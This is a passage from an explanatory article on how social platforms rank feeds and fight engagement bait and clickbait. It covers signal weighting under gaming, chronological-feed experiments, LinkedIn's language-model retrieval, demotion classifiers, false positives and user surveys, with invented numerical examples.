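- VFⱼ, its value-faithfulness, is how much higher the average prediction is for the better item than for the worse one, before any gaming.
- σⱼ², its variance, is how much the prediction would change if the model had learned from a different sample of data. Rare actions usually have a higher variance.
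- Aⱼ, its strategy-robustness, is how costly the behaviour is to fake. An amount of gaming e costs the producer ½Aⱼe².

As before, the platform ranks by a weighted sum, with weight wⱼ on behaviour j. Without gaming, the chance that the better item wins is

Φ( Σ wⱼVFⱼ / √(2 Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the better item's average lead, and the denominator is the typical size of the error. The best weights for the user turn out to be

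wⱼ ∝ VFⱼ / σⱼ².

An action should therefore get more weight if it is a better guide to value and less if it is hard to predict. Suppose, as an invented example, that saves have a value-faithfulness of 4 and a variance of 16, while likes have a value-faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 4. Saves are twice as faithful, but the formula gives them a weight of 4/16 = 0.25, compared with 2/4 = 0.5 for likes.

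| Weights | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|
| Saves only, or likes only | 76% |
| Two for a save, one for a like (by faithfulness alone) | 80% |
| One for a save, two for a like (optimal) | 84% |

Few people give signals that take effort, so the platform has less data to learn from. Netflix increasingly relied on what people watched rather than on their ratings because it had much more viewing data.

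The surprising result concerns gaming. At equilibrium, each producer's effort on behaviour j is

eⱼ = f × wⱼ / Aⱼ,

where f measures how likely a small gain in score is to change the order. Producers put more effort into actions with a high weight and less into those that are costly to fake. But both producers have the same costs and compete for the same prize, so they game equally and their efforts cancel out. The better item wins exactly as often as before. In this model, the best weights for the user don't depend on how easy a signal is to fake.

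That conclusion is fragile. Milli and colleagues note that it would fail if producers' effort made their items better, if gaming made the items worse, or if producers of bait could game more easily than honest ones. Someone who writes a useful guide but refuses to add "comment YES" loses to someone who adds it, so the effects of gaming don't cancel out.

Even in the basic model, producers are worse off when signals are easy to fake, because each has to spend effort just to keep up with the other. The weights that suit producers best therefore favour signals that are hard to fake. Producers have little reason to game when noise makes the order almost random, or when there is so little noise that the order is almost certain, because a small gain in score then rarely changes the order.

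Milli and colleagues tested the user's formula on data from about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. Of the six reactions they considered, they assumed that "love" showed a link's value and that each of the others did so to the extent that it correlated with "love". For 2017, they estimated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links, keeping only links with at least 100,000 views. They compared the result with weights that ignored noise and with Facebook's own rule that a reaction counts for five likes.

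The optimal weights gave users the most value, surfaced the least misinformation and favoured the highest-quality websites. The first result depends heavily on treating "love" as value. The other two are more persuasive, because the researchers took their misinformation labels from fact-checkers and their website ratings from a separate study. But the researchers were reordering links that people had already shared, so nobody had a chance to design a link for the new weights. The same formula might do worse a year after a platform adopted it.

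### Going back to chronological order

The most drastic replacement is to stop ranking posts by predicted engagement and show the newest first. Platforms have tried this on random groups of users, and Cunningham and colleagues collect the public results.

| Experiment | Use of the platform | Low-quality content |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after 10 days and still falling | – |
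| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% on average over three months | Share of views classed as untrustworthy up 70% |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% on average over three months | Share of views classed as untrustworthy up 20% |
| Twitter, from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day | Rate of "marginally abusive" posts up about 8% |

The rise in untrustworthy content on Facebook outweighs the fall in use. If the number of posts people saw fell in proportion to the time they spent, they saw 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36 times as many untrustworthy posts as before. On Instagram the figure would be 1.08.

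The ordinary feeds used predicted engagement but also penalized low-quality content. The chronological feeds usually kept some filters but probably dropped many of the penalties, which could account for the whole rise in untrustworthy content. These results therefore don't show that predicted engagement had been protecting people from bad sources. To separate the two causes, a platform would need a third group whose feed was chronological but kept every penalty.

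The fall in use is easier to interpret, since it appeared on three platforms and lasted for months or years. Few people choose the chronological feed, either. A 2022 study estimated that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the ranked feed. Lower use isn't necessarily bad for users, who may have just stopped scrolling sooner. But large ranking changes, including those tested in 2020, have typically moved broad measures such as political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which is too small to detect without a very large sample.

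Creators can also game chronological order, because its signal is the time of posting. An account that posts every hour will be near the top more often than one that posts once a week. Creators had little reason to try this during the experiments, which changed only some viewers' feeds.

### LinkedIn selects posts by meaning

On 12 March 2026, LinkedIn described a rebuilt feed that finds posts in a new way (PPC Land, 2026). The earlier feed used several systems to find recent activity in a member's network, local trends and posts that similar members had engaged with. The new one uses a large language model to match members with posts partly by subject.

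Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, explain how it works:

1. The system writes out each post as a passage of text that includes the author's job, the words of the post and figures for how popular it is.
2. It writes out each member in the same way, with their profile followed by a list of posts they have engaged with.
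3. A version of Meta's LLaMA 3 model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that acts as a position on a map. During training, the model learns to place members near posts they engaged with and away from posts they ignored.
4. When a member opens the feed, the system finds the posts nearest to that member and passes the top thousand or so to the next stage.

The system computes the positions in advance, so it can search hundreds of millions of posts in under 50 milliseconds. It can also recommend relevant posts to a new member who hasn't clicked on anything. For example, an electrical engineer might get posts about renewable energy because the language model has already learned that the subjects are related.

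This could weaken engagement bait, because "Comment YES if you agree" has hardly any subject and so shouldn't be a close match for anyone. But the system is still trained on engagement, and it counts a post as a good match if the member reacted to it, commented on it, reposted it or spent a long time on it. A member who types "YES" under a post therefore adds that post to their list of interests, and the system may look for others like it.

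LinkedIn's offline tests show how much engagement data contributes to retrieval. Ramanujam and colleagues measured what share of the posts the ranking model scored highest each version of the retriever could find. Random selection found 7%, and LLaMA 3 found 24% using only its understanding of the text, without any training on LinkedIn data. Training it on LinkedIn's engagement records raised that to 42%. The test treated the ranking model's choices as correct, and that model predicts engagement, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better posts.

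The engineers also tried to make the embeddings reflect popularity. The raw counts of likes and views they first gave the model had almost no correlation with how well posts matched members. When they gave popularity as a percentage instead and shortened the posts, the correlation rose to 0.12 and the system found about 15% more of the right posts. This brought retrieval into line with the ranking stage, but it also means that a post with inflated popularity figures may still have an advantage.

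In a live test, the new retriever raised the daily number of members who engaged with the feed by 0.2% and revenue by 0.8%. Gains were larger among members with few connections. Ramanujam and colleagues tested it on suggested posts from strangers, while most of what members saw still came from their own connections.

LinkedIn has also changed its ranking stage. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses up to 1,000 posts a member has seen, and how the member responded to each, to predict what they will do next. In live tests, the model raised time spent by 2.1% and the combined total of likes, comments and reshares by 3.5%. It didn't need about 80% of the old model's inputs, but popularity remained crucial. LinkedIn's engineers had earlier tried asking a language model whether a member would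 click on a post. That system was expensive and never beat the existing ranking in live use, partly because it handled numbers and the strength of personal connections badly.

LinkedIn still ranks posts by adding up weighted predictions. Tim Jurka, a vice-president of engineering there, told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that the weights now differ from member to member. Someone in marketing may want comments and followers, while someone preparing for a job interview wants advice. The formula also includes a prediction of whether the member will skip the post. Personal weights could make gaming harder, because the value of any one action to a creator varies across the audience, but Jurka gave no figures on whether they do.

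### YouTube and X

ByteByteGo's *How to Fight Clickbait* compares LinkedIn's system with YouTube's PLUM, which takes a different approach. PLUM gives each video a short code based on its content, so that similar videos have similar codes. A version of Google's Gemini model learns from these codes and from records of what people watched. It then generates the codes of videos that a user is likely to watch next, much as a chatbot generates the next word. More than 95% of the codes it produces correspond to real videos. According to ByteByteGo, PLUM found a much wider range of less popular videos than the previous system and raised click-through on YouTube Shorts by 4.96%.

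The wider range could help small creators who don't use bait. The rise in clicks is less clearly good, since we don't know what people clicked on and YouTube began moving away from clicks as a signal in 2012.

X also predicts engagement with a transformer, but it still ranks by one published set of weights. More accurate predictions would not correct an excessive weight on comments.

### Has engagement bait declined?

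Neither of LinkedIn's technical papers measures engagement bait. They report time spent, reactions, comments, shares and revenue, most of which would also rise if the feed showed more bait. ByteByteGo argues that selecting posts by meaning makes bait less effective, but it gives no measurements and concedes that creators can write posts to match popular topics. LinkedIn doesn't seem to have expected the new retrieval system to solve the problem alone. According to Social Media Today, it told members that "over the next few months" it would filter out engagement bait, such as "Comment 'Yes' if you agree".

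The closest thing to a result is a drop in views of "AI slop", LinkedIn's term for polished but empty posts that a machine probably wrote. Srinivasan said that views of posts the company classifies this way had fallen by 40% within a few weeks, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working*. LinkedIn had also introduced a button for reporting such posts and taken other steps against them, so the drop can't be attributed to the new retrieval. The company also defines and counts the slop itself.

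An outside count suggests less change, though it measures something different. The Straits Times' *AI writes almost half of LinkedIn posts despite slop crackdown* reported an analysis by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. The analysis found that the share of LinkedIn posts written entirely by AI rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July and then levelled off. Both figures could be right. LinkedIn may be showing people fewer of these posts while its users keep writing them, and it doesn't consider every AI-written post slop. People can also write "comment YES" posts without AI, so GPTZero's count doesn't measure how common those are.

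LinkedIn could measure bait directly with tools it already has. Jurka said product managers keep written definitions of good content in a text file and revise them when a reviewer or an AI system misjudges an example. With a similar definition of engagement bait, reviewers could label random samples of posts from the old and new retrievers without knowing which retriever showed each post. They would need to repeat the labeling some months after launch, when creators had had time to adapt.

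## How do engineers penalise content, and does it work?

Changing a signal's weight affects every post that receives that signal. A platform that halves the weight on comments to stop "comment YES" posts also lowers the score of a recipe post that started a real discussion. Engineers can instead try to identify the bait posts and lower only their scores. This penalty is called a demotion. The post stays up, but fewer people see it.

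Since 2016, Facebook has sorted its measures into "remove, reduce, and inform". It removes posts that break its rules, demotes problematic but permitted ones, and adds information to help people judge what they see (Rosen and Lyons, 2019, *Remove, Reduce, Inform*). Clickbait and misinformation mostly fall under "reduce". Users often say they dislike such posts, but Facebook allows them.

### From a complaint to a classifier

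Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) found in *What are you optimizing for?* that several companies handle unwanted content in much the same way. The companies identify a kind of unwanted content, build a labelled dataset of it, and use a model trained on those labels to adjust what the recommender shows. Facebook's work on clickbait headlines illustrates each step.

Engineers first need a definition precise enough that different people will classify the same headline the same way. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) defines a headline as clickbait if it withholds information that readers need to understand what the article is about, or if it exaggerates and so misleads them. For example, "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" leaves out who fell, while "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates because apples are bad only for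 people who eat too many.

Raters need a written guide with examples like these and rulings on hard cases. The guide also has to define what counts as one item. Rosen and Lyons give the example of Stories, in which users string together several photos or clips. A rater who looks at each one separately may miss a violation that is obvious from the whole sequence.

Facebook's staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines for the 2016 system, and a team reviewed thousands of them and checked one another's work. Agreement rates from such checks can be misleading when clickbait is rare, because raters will often agree by chance. Suppose 5% of headlines are clickbait, and two raters each label 5% as clickbait at random without reading any. They will agree on about 90.5% of headlines, mostly because both answered "no". Careful raters who agree on 95% are therefore only about halfway between chance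 agreement and perfect agreement.

Facebook's *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the labelled set had grown to hundreds of thousands of headlines, and that raters judged exaggeration and withholding information separately. A headline that calls ginger tea the secret of everlasting youth exaggerates but withholds nothing. A single yes-or-no label would make it hard for engineers to tell if their software caught one fault well and the other badly.

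They then train a classifier, which is software that estimates the probability that a new item belongs to the category. Facebook's 2016 version looked for phrases that were common in clickbait headlines but not in others, much as many spam filters do. Peysakhovich and Hendrix don't give a formula, but a simple spam filter works with ratios. If a phrase appears in 2% of clickbait headlines and 0.02% of the rest, it is 100 times as common in clickbait. If one headline in ten is clickbait, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the phrase raises them to 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%. The filter multiplies the odds again for a second phrase, treating the two phrases as unrelated. Clickbait phrases tend to occur together, so its estimate is often too high.

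Headline phrases also don't help engineers detect misleading pictures. Hamodi, Bokhari and Zhang (2017), in *Taking Action Against Video Clickbait*, announced demotions for images with a fake play button and for still pictures posted as videos. Engineers needed new definitions of these tricks and new ways to detect them. Stray and colleagues estimate that going from user research to a trained model takes months, if not years. Their main criticism is that the approach is reactive. Companies deal with one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and start with those their own designers happen to notice.

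### From a probability to a lower place in the feed

In the invented example, the "comment YES" post came first because the formula gave comments a weight of 5. Suppose the platform keeps that weight but adds a classifier for engagement bait and multiplies each score by (1 − 0.8 pBait).

| Post | Score before | pBait | Multiplier | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful guide | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
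| "Comment YES" post | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Friend's photo | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

The bait drops from first to last. If the classifier were less certain, with a pBait of 0.60, the bait would score 0.265 and stay just ahead of the photo at 0.259. It falls behind the guide only when pBait is above about 0.69.

The 0.8 is a matter of judgement. At that value, even a post that is certainly bait keeps a fifth of its score and can still reach someone who is very likely to want it. Engineers could instead apply the full penalty above some cutoff and none below it. That is easier to explain, but two nearly identical posts could then be treated very differently, and creators could avoid the penalty by staying just below the cutoff. Facebook uses graded demotions, whose size depends partly on the confidence of the prediction and partly on how often the poster has broken the rules before,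 according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*.

Stray and colleagues describe companies that also use the classifier before anyone opens the app, by adding the unwanted category to the recommender's training objectives or favouring product changes that make it less common. In *What if Recommendation Algorithms Like Facebook's Grappled Directly with Bad Content?* (2021), an engineer who has worked on recommenders since 1997 suggests training a single model with +1 for a post that someone engaged with and −10 for a post that the platform later removed. A post with a 30% chance of engagement would then have a negative expected score once its chance of removal passed 3%. The engineer argues that the usual practice of deleting bad posts from the training data hides the fact that engaging posts may be more likely to be bad. The engineer concedes that such a model might recommend only bland,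 inoffensive posts, and knew of no public test of the idea.

Before launch, the team tests the demotion on a random group of users to check whether they see less bait and how their use of the app changes. Appeals come after launch, and they work better for removals than for demotions because people can tell when their post has been removed. A demotion lowers a post's reach without the author knowing, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook is starting to share more about what it demotes*. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain a demotion to the person affected and to hear complaints if the post was demoted for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms. Whether this covers posts that only came close to doing so is open to argument.

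### What a false positive costs

A false positive is an honest post that the classifier mistakes for bait. Suppose the useful guide ends with "Did this fix it? Tell me yes or no" because its author wants to know. If that line raises its pBait from 0.10 to 0.70, its score falls to 0.11 and it ranks last, below the real bait at 0.14. Any pBait above 0.54 would have the same effect on its rank. The author loses most of their audience without being told why, and readers are less likely to see the most useful of the three posts.

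How often this happens depends heavily on how rare bait is. Take 100,000 posts, of which 2,000 are bait, and a classifier with two possible cutoffs:

| | Cautious cutoff | Aggressive cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bait caught | 1,200 (60%) | 1,800 (90%) |
| Honest posts demoted | 490 (0.5%) | 2,940 (3%) |
| Honest share of all demoted posts | 29% | 62% |

The aggressive cutoff wrongly demotes only 3% of honest posts, yet most of the posts it demotes are honest, because honest posts outnumber bait 49 to 1. Even a small error rate also produces many mistakes on a big platform. People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026). If nearly all are honest, an error rate of 0.5% would mean about 100,000 wrong decisions a day.

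Mark Zuckerberg described the same trade-off in January 2025, when he announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters took posts down. According to Grabien's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Changes to Meta's Censorship and Misinformation Policies*, he said the change "means we're gonna catch less bad stuff", but that fewer innocent people would lose their posts. Hendrix (2025) quotes him as saying the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". He was speaking about removals, but engineers can act on weaker evidence when they use a graded demotion, since a doubtful post loses only part of its score.

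Small penalties on honest posts may do no harm, because if every honest post lost 5% of its score, their relative order would stay the same. The harm comes from errors that repeatedly affect the same people. A maths teacher who ends every post with a yes-or-no question might get a pBait of 0.30 each time and so lose 24% of every post's score. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity classifiers misread language in ways biased by race and gender. When the size of a penalty also depends on an account's record, each mistake can increase the penalty for the next one.

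### From click ratios to language models

The earliest detectors used behaviour that suggested disappointment, such as a high ratio of clicks to shares, rather than the content of posts. If a thousand people click on a link and two of them share it, the headline probably promised more than the article delivered. But people rarely share articles about embarrassing subjects, such as haemorrhoids, even when the articles help them. Facebook also demoted links that people clicked and then quickly left. Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote that this helped, but that Pages were still relying on clickbait and users were still complaining. A quick return is ambiguous too, because some people leave quickly after finding the answer they wanted.

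Engineers use other hand-made signals to assess a whole website. In 2017 Facebook began to penalise sites with little content and disruptive advertising. Greg Marra, a product manager, said Facebook looked for pop-ups covering the content and for shocking adverts, such as ones showing toenail fungus (Poynter, 2017).

Click-Gap, which Facebook introduced in 2019, compares the number of clicks a website gets from Facebook with its place in the web graph, a map of which sites link to which. Sites with many links in and out are near the centre of the graph. Rosen and Lyons treat a huge number of clicks from Facebook to a site with very few links as a possible sign of low quality, because the site's success on Facebook doesn't match its standing elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues list a similar "search gap", based on how much traffic a page gets from search engines.

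Click-Gap works in any language, and a publisher can't easily manipulate it, because that would take links from many established sites. But it can't distinguish a content farm from a new local newspaper that has loyal readers on Facebook and few links from other sites.

By 2021, most large platforms had moved to classifiers trained on human labels. Stray and colleagues say, without giving figures, that these work better than hand-made signals alone, and attribute this to the larger amount of human feedback and the more flexible models. They also say clickbait is one of the easier cases. Checking whether a video is genuine can require interviewing a witness, which a classifier can't do, so platforms' misinformation models mostly look for untrustworthy websites and accounts, or for near copies of items fact-checkers have already debunked.

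Engineers can use the raters' guide more directly by giving a large language model the written definition and a post, and asking for a label and a reason. If the definition turns out to be wrong, they can edit it and run the model again, which is much quicker than having people relabel tens of thousands of headlines. The text file in which LinkedIn's product managers define good content would suit this approach. If the model is too slow or expensive to run on every post, engineers can have it label a sample and train a smaller classifier on those labels.

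A model that uses the meaning of a sentence is more likely to distinguish a genuine question, such as "did this fix it?", from engagement bait, such as "comment YES". But it may repeat the same mistake across millions of posts, so engineers still need to check it against human labels for posts they didn't use when writing its instructions.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to judge the result. When 2% of posts are bait, software that never labels anything as bait is 98% accurate. It is much more informative to measure precision, the share of flagged posts that really are bait, and recall, the share of all bait that the software finds. At the aggressive cutoff above, precision is 38% and recall is 90%. We can't calculate either figure from LinkedIn's reported 40% fall in views of "AI slop", and views would also seem to fall if creators learned to write slop that the company's system missed.

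### Removal, exclusion, demotion and penalties on accounts

Once a platform has found the content, it has to choose a penalty.

| Penalty | Who can still see the post | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nobody | A mistake silences the author completely |
| Exclusion from recommendations | Followers, and people who look for it | Large accounts keep most of their audience |
| Graded demotion | Anyone, but less often | Strong engagement can outweigh a small penalty |
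| Penalty on an account or website | Anyone, but everything it posts ranks lower | Good posts suffer for bad ones |

Instagram may exclude sexually suggestive photos from its Explore page and hashtag pages, though followers still see them in their feeds. In 2019, YouTube similarly began recommending borderline videos and harmful misinformation less often, while leaving them on the site. These included claims that the earth is flat or that a phony cure works for a serious illness. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of its content, but we can't infer much about the effect on viewers from that figure, since a small share of videos can account for a large share of viewing.

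Platforms also demote posts temporarily. Facebook lowers the ranking of posts that its software suspects of breaking the rules while they wait for human review, according to the 2022 news article *Facebook news feed downranking integrity bug*.

Account penalties rely on the fact that several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a platform penalises an account when the classifier flags at least three of its last ten posts. With the aggressive cutoff, which wrongly flags 3% of honest posts, an honest account has only about a 0.3% chance of reaching three flags. An account that posts only bait will almost certainly reach three, but one that posts bait a fifth of the time will escape the penalty about two times in three. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true of errors on the maths teacher's posts.

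Facebook's 2016 clickbait penalty worked this way. It lowered the ranking of links from Pages and websites that consistently used clickbait headlines, and it ended when they stopped. The 2017 version also penalised individual posts, as Digiday's *What to know about Facebook's war on clickbait* notes, so a Page could no longer hide a few clickbait headlines among its ordinary ones. In 2019 Facebook began limiting the reach of groups that repeatedly shared stories fact-checkers had rated false. In remarks published by Stanford Law School, Nathaniel Persily, then co-director of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, argued that platforms should go further and demote everything from people who repeatedly share misleading content, even their posts about baseball. This would be a strong deterrent, but it would not improve the quality of those people's other posts.

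### Unoriginal and mass-produced content

Platforms that pay creators can also withhold the money, as YouTube does with channels that turn out large numbers of nearly identical videos. In July 2026 it renamed its rule against "inauthentic content" and sorted the banned material into three kinds. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* lists them as generic or template-based videos, including tutorials that repackage widely available material; off-putting or manipulative videos made to attract clicks, such as staged-looking scenes of animals in distress and their rescue; and AI-generated personas who discuss sensitive subjects such as finance, law or health care. Net Influencer reports that Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, insisted this was a clarification, not a new policy.

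YouTube says its rule on generic content applies to videos that look made from a template, or that feel repetitive after a viewer has watched several in a row from the same channel. A rater therefore has to judge the whole channel, because any one video might seem fine. An earlier version of the rule listed examples, including readings of other people's articles, songs changed only in pitch or speed, and slideshows with little or no commentary. AI-generated videos could break it if they seemed mass-produced, and so could hand-edited videos, according to PPC Land. Reaction videos and compilations come under a separate rule on reused content, and can earn money if the creator has added significant commentary or changes.

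Taking away a channel's payment without reducing its reach should work well if the channel exists only to collect advertising revenue, but a creator who uses videos to sell a course can carry on as before. The rule is also hard to apply fairly because, as YouTube acknowledges, many good channels use the same format every week. Creators can ask for a review when YouTube's systems decide that a video isn't suitable for adverts, according to YouTube's *Monetization systems or 'the ads algorithm' explained*.

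Meta's position on unoriginal content is unclear. *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* lists material repurposed mainly from other sources among the things Meta discourages. But according to the change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, in October 2023 the company stopped demoting Pages that post unoriginal videos. In July 2025 it also deleted its guidelines on unoriginal news articles and on websites with little original content, without saying whether it had stopped demoting them.

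### Borderline content and the incentive to approach the line

The best-known case for demotion rests on Zuckerberg's claim in November 2018 that posts get more engagement as they approach the limit of Facebook's rules. He made the claim on a call that Bloomberg News covered in *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018), and in a written note, where he added that it held wherever the company drew the line. If he is right, stricter rules can't solve the problem. If Facebook banned the most provocative tenth of permitted posts, the posts just inside the new limit would become the most engaging.

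His answer was to change the incentive for creators to post content close to the limit of what Facebook allows. The note, which Packt Hub calls a plan to demote "borderline (click-bait) content", included two curves. The first shows engagement rising as posts near the limit. The second shows distribution falling instead because of Facebook's penalties, so that the most provocative permitted posts reach the fewest people.

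Penalising content works only if the penalty grows faster than the engagement. Suppose that, without a penalty, an ordinary post reaches 100 people, a provocative one reaches 150, and one that almost breaks the rules reaches 250.

| Post | No penalty | 30% off both provocative kinds | 40% off, then 70% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Provocative | 150 | 105 | 90 |
| Almost against the rules | 250 | 175 | 75 |

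The flat 30% penalty reduces how many people see provocative posts, so it would look like a success in a test on viewers. But creators would still do best by going as close to the line as they could. The steeper penalty reverses that incentive only if the classifier catches enough of the posts. If missed posts escape the penalty, the classifier has to catch at least 86% of the most extreme posts for the 70% penalty to bring their average reach down to 100.

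A classifier also has to measure how close a post comes to breaking the rules, which is different from how likely it is to have broken them. A probability of 0.5 might describe a clearly provocative but permitted joke, or a blurred image that is either harmless or prohibited. Facebook demoted both borderline posts and suspected violations, and a demotion that makes sense for the joke could be far too small for the image if it turned out to be prohibited.

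### What the long experiments found

The Facebook holdout and YouTube's test on "trashy" videos are the main public evidence on how quality demotions affect users' activity, and Cunningham and colleagues report both second-hand. Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality penalties were more active after one month but less active after two years. YouTube lost watch time at first but recovered it within three months. Facebook's one-month figure comes from a leaked document, and its two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive quoted in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018).

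The two results are consistent. Users who see less clickbait engage less at first, because some of them would have clicked on it. They seem to come back more often later, presumably because they have had fewer disappointing visits. A team that judged either change after the usual week or two would have seen only the drop in engagement.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, and the evidence has other gaps. Executives tend not to tell authors about demotions that failed. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how large Facebook's two-year loss was. The Facebook group also lost several penalties at once, and those on clickbait and ad-filled pages mattered most, so the result is weaker evidence about penalties on nudity or partisan anger, which users may enjoy. Tech Policy Press describes experiments at Meta lasting at least two years in which many users without protection from harmful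 content disengaged or quit, while those with the strongest protection became more engaged. These experiments may well include the same holdout, so I wouldn't count them as separate confirmation.

Both experiments probably understate the benefit, because they couldn't measure how much more bait creators would have made if nobody's feed had penalised it. But demotions had not solved Facebook's problem by 2020. An internal analysis that year found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, were more likely than average to seem "bad for the world" to users and less likely to seem good for it.

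A demotion can also make a feed worse. When Facebook tried to mute politics by demoting posts on sensitive topics, views of publishers it considered high-quality, such as CNN and Fox News, fell more than views of less trusted outlets, and complaints about misinformation rose, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*. The Techdirt article says the likely reason is that established outlets cover sensitive topics more. If a newspaper gets 60% of its views from such topics and a dubious site gets 20%, halving those views reduces the newspaper's total by 30% and the dubious site's by only 10%. Even a classifier that identified political posts perfectly could produce this result, because the team had chosen the wrong category to penalise.

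### Objections to demotion

In 2018 the Cato Institute asked why Facebook should make borderline posts harder to find if its rules permit them and people want to engage with them. It doubted that users shared Zuckerberg's ambition to improve public discourse. There is a good reason to demote clickbait, because its headlines mislead readers into clicking, and in the long run people seem to use a feed more when it contains less of it. The case for demoting crude jokes or angry politics is weaker. Zuckerberg's claim that people say afterwards they don't like such posts may be true on average, but plenty of individuals do like them.

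Meta has since moved towards letting users decide. It dropped its general guideline on borderline content in October 2023 and now makes such posts less visible to people who prefer not to see them. Users can also strengthen many demotions or switch them off, according to Meta (2024). This answers the charge of paternalism fairly well, but it weakens the 2018 argument, because creators of borderline posts now mainly lose viewers who didn't want the posts and keep the enthusiasts who made them worth posting.

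The Cato Institute also doubted that Facebook could draw lines consistently without appearing politically biased. One of its examples was whether to restrict a post praising *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence whose treatment of race many people found offensive. Political pressure can also protect content from penalties. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a leaked note by a Facebook employee, claims that the communications and public policy teams often blocked changes, including algorithm changes, that could harm powerful political actors. FIRE, an American free-speech group, recommends narrow, well-defined and consistently enforced rules for political speech. A definition of clickbait can come close to that standard, but "borderline" content is hard to define narrowly because it consists of whatever the written rules allow but the company would rather people didn't see.

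Outsiders can't check for bias if they don't know what a platform demotes. Facebook first published its demotion guidelines in September 2021, in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021). New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* (2021) credited Facebook with being the first internet platform to release such a comprehensive set, but complained that it still hadn't shown how demotion affected the reach of harmful posts. Facebook officials worried that more detail would help people game the system. That is a reasonable defence for keeping a list of telltale phrases private, but a poor one for withholding totals that would teach spammers very little, such as how many posts the company demoted last month, by how much, and how many of those decisions a second reviewer would reverse.

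Platforms also penalise patterns that tend to accompany bad content. Tobitt (2021) reported in *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion* that Facebook's 2021 guidelines included a penalty for news articles without bylines. Anonymous content farms leave out bylines, but so does The Economist. Such rules appeal to companies because nobody there has to judge whether an article is any good, which spares them some accusations of bias. Engineers could make fewer mistakes by using the missing byline as one input to a classifier trained on human judgements of quality. It would then count for little if everything else about the site looked sound, but the company would have to admit that it was judging quality.

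Meta has given up several of these indirect penalties. It stopped demoting articles without bylines in March 2022 and stopped using its "broadly untrusted" rating of news publishers a year later. In July 2025 it deleted fourteen guidelines, including those on Click-Gap, ad farms and repeat offenders. But according to Meta's general description of demotions, updated the same day, their size still depends on a poster's past violations. The log's dates are also unreliable, because Meta recorded only in October 2024 that it hadn't used its demotion of fake accounts since 2022.

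## Can users' own answers correct the ranking?

When a platform penalises engagement bait, its staff decide what counts as bait. The platform can also ask its users. In an item-level survey, it asks a user about one item, such as whether a video was worth their time. Cunningham and colleagues wrote up a workshop at which five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys.

A user's answer can clarify what a click or a like leaves unclear. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards show may care about the singer or only about the dress. Surveys also pick up dissatisfaction, which is rare in engagement data. *USM* (2024) describes a system that shows surveys in the feed and adds the predicted answers to the ranking, because recommenders otherwise tend to neglect negative feedback. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), some of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, add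 that other people's answers don't influence a user's own.

Surveys are also harder to game than comments. The platform randomly chooses whom to survey and about which post, so a creator who can collect four hundred "YES" comments has no easy way to collect as many favourable survey answers.

### From a few thousand answers to every feed

Five thousand randomly sampled answers are enough to estimate users' average opinion of a feed to within about 1.4 percentage points, but far too few to rate each video, because almost every video on a large platform will have no answers. Engineers therefore use the answers to train a model that predicts what any user would say about any video.

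Engineers start with random sampling. A survey shown only to people who finished a video would miss those who gave up on it, so the survey also has to appear after skipped videos.

Most people ignore surveys, and those who respond aren't typical. Suppose a platform asks 10,000 heavy users and 10,000 light users about a video they have just seen. Of the heavy users, 10% respond, and 60% of those liked the video. Of the light users, 2% respond, and 30% of those liked it. The platform gets 1,200 answers, of which 55% are favourable, but five-sixths of them come from heavy users, who were only half of those asked. To correct for this, engineers weight each answer by one divided by the user's chance of responding. A heavy user's answer then counts as 10 and a light user's as 50, and the favourable share falls to 45%. The correction assumes that light users who respond have much the same opinions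 as light users who don't.

Engineers then need a model that predicts users' answers. If they mixed the answers into the usual training data, billions of clicks and views would outweigh them. One solution is a small separate model whose inputs are the main system's predictions, such as the chance that the user will like or share a video. The main system has already learned from the clicks and views, so the small model only has to learn which combinations of predictions go with good answers.

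Finally, engineers add the predicted answer to the value function as another term. In the invented example with the "comment YES" post, suppose they add 0.5 times the predicted chance of a good answer.

| Post | Engagement score | Chance of a good answer | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful guide | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| "Comment YES" post | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
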